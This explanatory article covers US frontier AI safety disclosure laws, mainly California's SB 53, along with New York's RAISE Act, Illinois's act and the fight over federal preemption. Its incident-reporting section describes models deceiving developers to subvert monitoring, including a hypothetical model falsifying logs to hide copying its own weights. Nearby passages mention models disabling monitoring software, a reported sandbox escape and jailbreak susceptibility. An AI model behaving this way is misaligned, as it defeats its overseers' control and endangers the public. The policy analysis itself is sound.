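# AI safety disclosure duties of frontier developers in the United States

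## What developers disclose and who can require it

AI safety disclosure duties legally require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to tell the public or a government agency how they assess and limit those models' dangers. In the United States, these duties come mostly from state law. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, although a few general federal laws apply to parts of the subject. Companies began publishing much of this information voluntarily, and some of the disclosures are still voluntary.

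### Frontier models and the documents about them

The duties apply to frontier models, a term that began as a loose description. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to train. Legislators defined the term by computing power because they wanted a threshold that a company could check before it starts training. In law, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do this, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

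A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Nearly all of these duties concern catastrophic risk. California's statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines this narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased decisions and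 harm to a single user, however serious.

Companies set out their approach to such risks in a frontier AI framework, also known as a safety framework. The developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets thresholds for deciding when a model has them, and states which safeguards it will then apply. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has tested filters against such requests and secured the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) notes that leading companies were publishing such documents, under names such as "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies, before any law required them.

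A system card, or model card, covers one model and usually comes out with it. It typically gives technical details, scores on standard benchmarks, and the results of safety tests by the company or outside evaluators. Readers can compare what the company promised in its framework with what it reports having done for a particular model, though both documents come from the developer.

Outsiders can do little to reduce that dependence. Anyone can query a released model, and independent researchers do so systematically. But outsiders cannot examine a model before its release unless the company lets them, and they cannot see how well the company protects the weights or how its staff use models kept for internal use. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and pre-release testing.

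Even which models count as frontier models isn't publicly known. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list includes no model from Anthropic or Google, which probably has more to do with how little companies reveal about their training runs than with how many frontier models exist. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. They told the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year, to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

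Voluntary publication left large gaps. According to CSIS, the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four may have done such testing without publishing the results, but outsiders could not have known whether they had.

### Publishing and reporting in confidence

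A legislature can require a company to publish information or to give it confidentially to an agency. Publication lets researchers, customers and competitors check the company's claims, but a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers. California therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

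Confidential reporting covers matters that companies would be reluctant to publish. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large frontier developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The statute exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public could not learn from it which company had lost control of a model, for example.

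The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to publish a redacted copy of an outside auditor's report, but it exempts any unredacted version that reaches the state from Illinois's freedom of information law.

Confidentiality also affects which governments see a report. California's attorney general and Cal OES may share incident reports with the federal government or other state agencies, but the statute does not require them to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

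### Who holds the power

States can regulate companies that do business within their borders unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents it. Developers generally offer the same model nationwide, so a large state's rules have effects well beyond its borders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together set "a de facto national compliance standard." This is plausible because the statutes are similar. For example, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's closing statement of legislative intent almost word for word.

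Federal agencies have so far relied mainly on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly considered government review of models before release. According to CSIS, the June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme, in which participating companies give the government early access to their models. What the government learns this way is not automatically made public.

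The Trump administration has opposed state legislation on the subject. An executive order of December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," created a litigation task force, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and states have continued to legislate. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

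Congress does have the power to displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. It has not used it here. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The proposals since then have tended to pair preemption with some federal rules:

- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.
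- Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, discusses a House bill numbered H.R. 9925.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft by Senate negotiators that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

These are a small part of the total. By mid-September, the House and Senate had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

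Courts decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one or with the Constitution. The First Amendment matters most for disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. xAI has already sued California over a separate statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data, according to the Legislature's digest.

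### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have faced new liability if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms," and would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. Companies renting out computing power would have had to monitor what their customers developed.

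Supporters of the bill argued that California should act if Congress would not. Opponents saw a large new legal risk for developers and feared that cloud providers would end up spying on their customers. The shutdown rule was awkward for open-source developers in particular, because they cannot shut down other people's copies of a model once they release its weights. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

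Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Industry had complained that it demanded too much of the companies it covered, but in his veto message Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

That same month Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The final version, published on June 17, 2025, gave legislators principles and a motto, "trust but verify," without endorsing a particular bill. Under this approach, companies publish information about their systems according to clear standards, and outsiders get the means to test their claims. The report recommended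 independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events after release. It drew partly on the history of consumer products and energy, arguing that regulation in those areas worked better when it used the industry's expertise and also checked its safety claims independently.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of this into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor." The bill dropped the earlier liability, shutdown and cloud-monitoring provisions. It mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and it backs these duties with whistleblower protections and civil penalties. The law relies more on trust in developers than on verification. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, so a large frontier developer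 need only disclose the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators. Illinois later became the first state to mandate independent audits.

SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it largely does not address Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may then require further legislation. Newsom still signed the bill on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

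New York followed the blueprint closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the final version as closer to California's law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that registration for large frontier developers opened on November 10, 2026, a week before the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit.

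### Status on December 6, 2026

| Instrument | Status | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Since January 1, 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | In force | Since January 1, 2026 | CalMatters |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet effective | Starts January 1, 2027, also the deadline for large frontier developers to register | EconoTimes |
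| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Enacted, not yet effective | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Five companies taking part by June 2026 | CSIS |
| Executive order of June 2026 on early government access | Voluntary | Companies choose whether to take part | CSIS |
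| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Company pledges from May 2024 | CSIS |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Proposed | House discussion draft, June 2026; three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | House bill, 2026 | Restrepo |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Proposed | September 2026; would override state AI laws | Stan |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Proposed | Pending in June 2026; includes mandatory audits | CSIS |
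| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Proposed | Pending in June 2026; close to California's law | CSIS |

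## California's SB 53: what developers must publish

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework that applies to all their frontier models. It also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each frontier model it releases. The companies decide most of what goes into these documents, within limits set by the statute's exact wording.

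### Which companies and models the law covers

The threshold of 10^26 operations is cumulative. Besides the original training and fine-tuning, the statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, counts reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) and any other material modification. Companies seldom publish the total, so outsiders usually estimate it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

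Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model is trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold. If the company then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with more than a trillion parameters can therefore stay well under the threshold.

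The statute leaves open some questions about how to count the computing used to train a model. For example, companies often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the text does not specify whether the larger model's computing counts. If it doesn't, the small model could have much of the larger one's ability without legally being a frontier model.

A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A startup that fine-tunes another company's published model therefore does not qualify. Because intended use counts, some duties can begin when a large training run starts, before the model is finished.

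Large frontier developers are then identified by revenue. The test counts gross revenue from every source for the developer and its affiliates, which are any companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in nearly final form. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would stay in the lower tier.

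California does not require developers to register, so any list of covered companies relies on estimates. OpenAI and xAI are most clearly in the upper tier. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) named both as having models that outside analysts put over the threshold, and they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The three models on Epoch AI's list in May 2026 also came from these two companies. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and xAI can count the revenue of the social network X, with which it merged in 2025.

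Anthropic, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, but there is little public evidence about how much computing power they use. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim chart Epoch AI's estimates for models up to 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a preview of Llama 4 Behemoth. None of these was on the list of three, but all of them are now old. Anthropic at least acts as though the law covers it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) notes that the company publishes a "Frontier Compliance Framework" whose promise about revisions follows the statute almost word for word.

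These estimates place no company in the lower tier, which may be nearly empty because few companies could pay for training on this scale without large revenue or a wealthy parent company.

Some capable models probably fall outside the law. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* uses "frontier" for the most capable current systems and lists Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 beside models from the big American companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that DeepSeek's 2025 models were below California's threshold, even though CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Assembly committee gave DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model. It also noted that the European Union's default threshold for models that pose systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and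 that the EU's regulator can consider other measures, such as the number of users.

Under SB 53, only the Legislature can change the definition of a covered developer. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation. The Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, can only recommend changes. These may include criteria beyond computing and revenue, such as what a model can do.

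### Which risks count as catastrophic

The framework, and most of what a large developer adds to its transparency reports, concerns catastrophic risk. This is the risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, a model committing a cyberattack or crime without human supervision, or a loss of control over the model. The only crimes that count are acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them.

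These conditions can exclude very large harms. If a model ran a thousand separate scams that each took $2 million, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single scam would come near the threshold unless a court treated the campaign as one incident. If criminals closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital network, the attack might not count however much damage it did, because the cyberattack category covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. Help with a weapon counts with or without such oversight.

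The statute also explicitly excludes some risks. A developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Information in a textbook would qualify, but information available only from a rival's chatbot would not. This exclusion fits the advice of the governor's working group, quoted by the committee, to focus on risks beyond those that society already accepts from tools such as search engines.

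The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, presumably including lawful military uses. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of equity does not. If a cyberattack reduced a company's market value by $5 billion and did $200 million of damage to its systems, only the $200 million would count.

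### What goes into a frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and conspicuously publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The statute does not specify what that approach should be.

The company must explain how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could make it catastrophically dangerous, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. It may set several tiers, with stricter safeguards at each higher tier. The law does not require a particular test or numerical threshold.

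The framework describes the safeguards that the company applies in response to its risk assessments. It also describes how the company reviews the assessment results and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute does not forbid a release if the review goes badly. However, a company that promises in its framework not to release a model in that case must keep the promise, because the statute requires it to comply with its framework.

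The company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations, but it does not have to hire any. The committee reads this as a requirement to disclose "whether third parties are involved."

Developers must describe the cybersecurity practices they use to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This requirement does not cover weights that a company has already published, because anyone can copy them.

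**Governance.** The company describes the internal practices that ensure its staff carry out the rest of the framework. For example, in passages of its Preparedness Framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to documenting the reports sent to its safety advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning. It also commits to letting employees request a summary of test results, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

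The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. This matters because companies may use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers. The public can read the company's general approach but not the assessments. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made those public too.

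The remaining subjects are the use of national, international and industry standards, the response to critical safety incidents, and the criteria for updating the framework. When describing these criteria, the developer must also explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report. Each company therefore has some influence over when that duty applies.

A company can keep the framework SB 53 requires separate from its older voluntary policy. Anthropic has both a compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security audit commitments from the policy to the compliance framework without any notice connecting the two. The statute has no rule for how far a promise in a separate voluntary policy binds a company. But it defines a framework by its content, as the documented protocols for managing catastrophic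 risk, so a company could not necessarily escape a promise by putting it under another title.

### Changing the framework and following it

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." It may conclude that no update is needed. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The statute does not define "material modification." It also lets a company publish a modified framework up to a month after changing it, so the public could be reading an outdated version in the meantime. If a company relaxed a threshold and released a model the next day, it would still have to publish a transparency report with the model, including the steps it had taken to fulfill the framework, but readers might not yet have the new framework to compare it with. The company must publish each modified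 version, but the statute does not require it to keep the old ones online. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and according to Zhu the company has withdrawn the first three from its portal. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but cannot check it against the earlier texts.

Zhu's study is the best evidence so far on how well companies explain revisions. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. Eight of the pairs had a published account, while the other four, all from xAI, had none. In those eight, Zhu counted 392 material changes, and a reader relying on the company's account could not have fully identified 64 percent of them. Many of these changes belonged to a general class that the account mentioned without enough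 detail. The share falls to 30 percent under a more lenient standard that credits such mentions.

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and 75 percent of them weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what they added.

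The percentages call for some caution because language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks, and no second person coded the documents. The checks agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. The sample also includes companies that California's law may not reach, such as South Korea's Naver. Still, the main weakness Zhu identifies is visible in the statute itself, because a company can justify changing its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction, which a marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy. The marked-up copy Anthropic published with version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy showed all five material changes, two of which the accompanying written accounts did not fully identify.

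A company can change its framework, but it must follow the current version until it does. This is the strongest part of the law because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty that the attorney general can enforce with civil penalties. The allegation against OpenAI over its Astra releases concerns this duty. An awkward side effect is that the more precisely a company describes what it will do, the easier it is to show that it has not done so.

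### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Even a release to a single customer counts. Sharing a model primarily so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count. Internal use doesn't count either, so a company could use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

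The size of the developer determines the contents:

| Contents of the report | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and a way for people to contact it | Required | Required |
| Release date, supported languages and types of output | Required | Required |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Required | Required |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments under the framework | Not required | Required |
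| Summary of the results | Not required | Required |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Not required | Required |
| Other steps taken to fulfill the framework | Not required | Required |

The shorter report contains almost nothing about safety. A company could copy most of it from a product page. A reader would learn what the model is for, but not whether anyone had tested it for dangerous capabilities. The committee describes this as deliberate, with heavier duties for companies that have more resources and a baseline for everyone else.

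Large developers only have to provide summaries, and the law sets no minimum length or format. They may put the information in a system card, as many were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had committed in its Preparedness Framework to publishing the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind each major release decision. The statute does not expressly require that reasoning. It encourages but does not require reports that match or exceed the industry's best practices.

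The Legislature's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." SB 53 makes reporting mandatory, but without a common template it is hardly standardized. The committee had warned that model cards vary so much in depth that some models can look inherently safer than others, and the final law allows that variation to continue.

### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact material for reasons of secrecy or security, or when another law requires them to withhold it. They must keep the full text for five years. Because no official approves redactions in advance, this duty mainly preserves evidence in case the attorney general later investigates.

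Summaries may leave out more information than redactions do. A large developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments, and leaving a detail out of a summary is not clearly a redaction. Suppose a company ran ten tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons, and one gave a worrying result. The company would have to explain why if it blacked out that result in a published report, but it might not have to if it summarized the results only in general terms, provided that the summary was not misleading.

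SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to the required documents, so it appears to also cover blog posts and executives' interviews.

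A statement does not break the rule if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran sensible tests and concluded that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen would probably be protected if later research proved it wrong. A developer that reached the same conclusion without testing the model might not be, even if it was sincere. Legislators added the exception while narrowing the bill to address opposition.

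### The argument over self-set thresholds

The committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Each company decides what counts as a dangerous capability, how to test for it and what to do if a model has it. Most of the dispute about SB 53 is over whether that freedom makes the law adaptable or leaves it with little substance.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with AI, so requiring transparency is a sensible first step. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that the state could entrench bad rules by fixing the details too early or act too late by waiting for better evidence. They argue that SB 53 eases this problem by letting companies design their own methods while producing evidence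 that governments can use to write better rules later.

Several of these contributors have a stake in the subject. Singer was a lead writer of the California report behind the law, and Cuéllar, who helped lead that study, has since joined Anthropic. Another of the writers now works at Cal OES, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI. Their argument can still be judged on its merits. They describe SB 53 as a first step that California will need to build on, and they regard how detailed frameworks should be as a question the state still has to settle.

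Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself, a danger that the statute does not name. A company can adopt such a threshold as soon as its researchers see the need, but it can loosen one just as quickly. As Zhu documents, DeepMind's threshold once referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x," from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The revised version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates," so outsiders have no figure to check, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened."

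Critics think SB 53 gives developers too much freedom. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The statute would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it identified in a model already in use. ARI also objects that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that the law delivers only "disclosure of intentions." It rates the law "vague" on safety and accountability, partly because the law neither prohibits dangerous releases nor requires independent audits. Some of its other complaints, such as the absence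 of rules on training-data rights, concern problems that SB 53 was never meant to address.

ARI's example is extreme, but its reading of the statute seems largely right. A framework must cover all ten subjects, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it is not "compliant," as when a company leaves out the security of its weights. A company that addressed every subject in two bland sentences would be much harder to pursue, because the statute sets no standard for adequacy. Its reputation would still suffer, since researchers and customers could see how little it had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, and comparisons like this make a weak framework conspicuous. Whether embarrassment is enough to make a company strengthen its framework probably depends on how much its customers care.

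Vague commitments may also be legally safer. A company that promises to run a named test before every release can break that promise, but one that promises "appropriate evaluations" can hardly fail to keep it. Counting only revisions that came with an account, Zhu found that the share of weakenings was 78 percent in the three completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72 percent in the five completed afterward. These figures give no sign that the law pushed companies toward vaguer or weaker commitments, which might have raised the share, but eight revisions are too few to settle the matter, and companies knew the law was coming before it took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect companies' practices or actual harm.

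Some opponents thought even these duties were too heavy. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. For a company that already published a framework and detailed system cards, the law mostly added legal consequences to existing practice. A new entrant would have to write the documents from scratch, although companies below the revenue threshold do not have to publish a framework.

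A compromise would let companies keep writing their own frameworks but have the government set minimum standards of adequacy. ARI (2026) proposed this for federal law in August, along with independent assurance that companies meet the standards. An agency could revise the standards faster than a legislature could, which partly answers the objection about speed, but officials would still need enough expertise to judge what is adequate.

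California's government has since moved in the same direction. On November 18, 2026, it released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), criticizes Washington for leaving AI regulation to the companies, which it compares to a fox guarding a henhouse. SB 53 still lets the companies set the thresholds, and changing that would require legislation.

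## California's SB 53: confidential reports, whistleblowers and penalties

Under SB 53, California's government also receives confidential reports from developers and whistleblowers. These reports matter because the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press coverage, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

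The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the company), if this leads to someone's death or injury.
2. Harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone.
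4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was injured, the company would not have to tell the state. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that had caused harm as one of the late changes to the bill.

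The second kind is harder to interpret because the text does not specify whether the harm must reach the scale that defines a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a model attacked a hospital network on its own and could have killed hundreds of people, but engineers stopped it after two patients were hurt. A cautious company would report this, but another might argue that it didn't have to because the catastrophe never materialized.

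Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. It would probably cover a model that, while doing routine coding work inside a company, falsified its activity logs to hide that it was copying its own weights to an outside server. The same behavior would not count in a test of whether the model would deceive its overseers.

This exception applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only during evaluations designed to elicit deception. A company would have to report a death caused by loss of control even if it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and a later article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describe the exception too broadly. Both suggest that the law excludes incidents during safety evaluations in general.

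The definition does not exclude unreleased models either. Developers must state in each report whether the incident involved internal use. However, a model early in its training may not yet have passed 10^26 operations, in which case it would not legally be a frontier model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The second change would probably matter more, because it would remove the need for an injury.

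### Deadlines and recipients

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This could be a local police department, so Cal OES may not be the first agency informed.

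Suppose a company discovers on May 1 that a model outside its control has injured a worker at a chemical plant. It has until May 16 to report to Cal OES. If it learns on May 3 that the model can still operate the plant's valves and might injure others, it must alert an appropriate authority by May 4.

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Timing | What the state must later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
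| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Anonymized, aggregated information each year from 2027 |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | No separate report |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
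| Whistleblower report to the state | Covered employees | Attorney general | No deadline | Anonymized, aggregated information each year from 2027 |

Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then declare that it will follow those standards instead of California's. Breaking the federal standards would then also violate SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for companies that supply models to the military.

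### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months by default, but a company can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. An assessment might consider whether a model that writes much of a company's code could insert a hidden flaw or disable the software that monitors it.

Cal OES receives only the summary and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute doesn't specify what an assessment must test or how detailed its summary must be. In a November 2025 opinion article, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the agency has the power to specify these details and could use it to make companies investigate risks more thoroughly. The statute does not clearly grant that power. It tells Cal OES to create a way to submit the summaries,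 and it expressly authorizes the agency to adopt regulations only on federal substitutes.

### What the public can learn

Whistleblower reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are incident reports and internal-use summaries. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on access to government records, and they said the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

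That is a good reason to withhold some details, such as an unrepaired security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred. KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but not to tell the public when an AI model has escaped its test environment.

Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must also report yearly on covered employees' disclosures, in the same anonymized and aggregated form as Cal OES's report on incidents. Anonymizing may be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES received only one report in a year, even a vague description might reveal who filed it, so the agency might have to leave out nearly everything of interest. The statute does not require any public account of the internal-use summaries.

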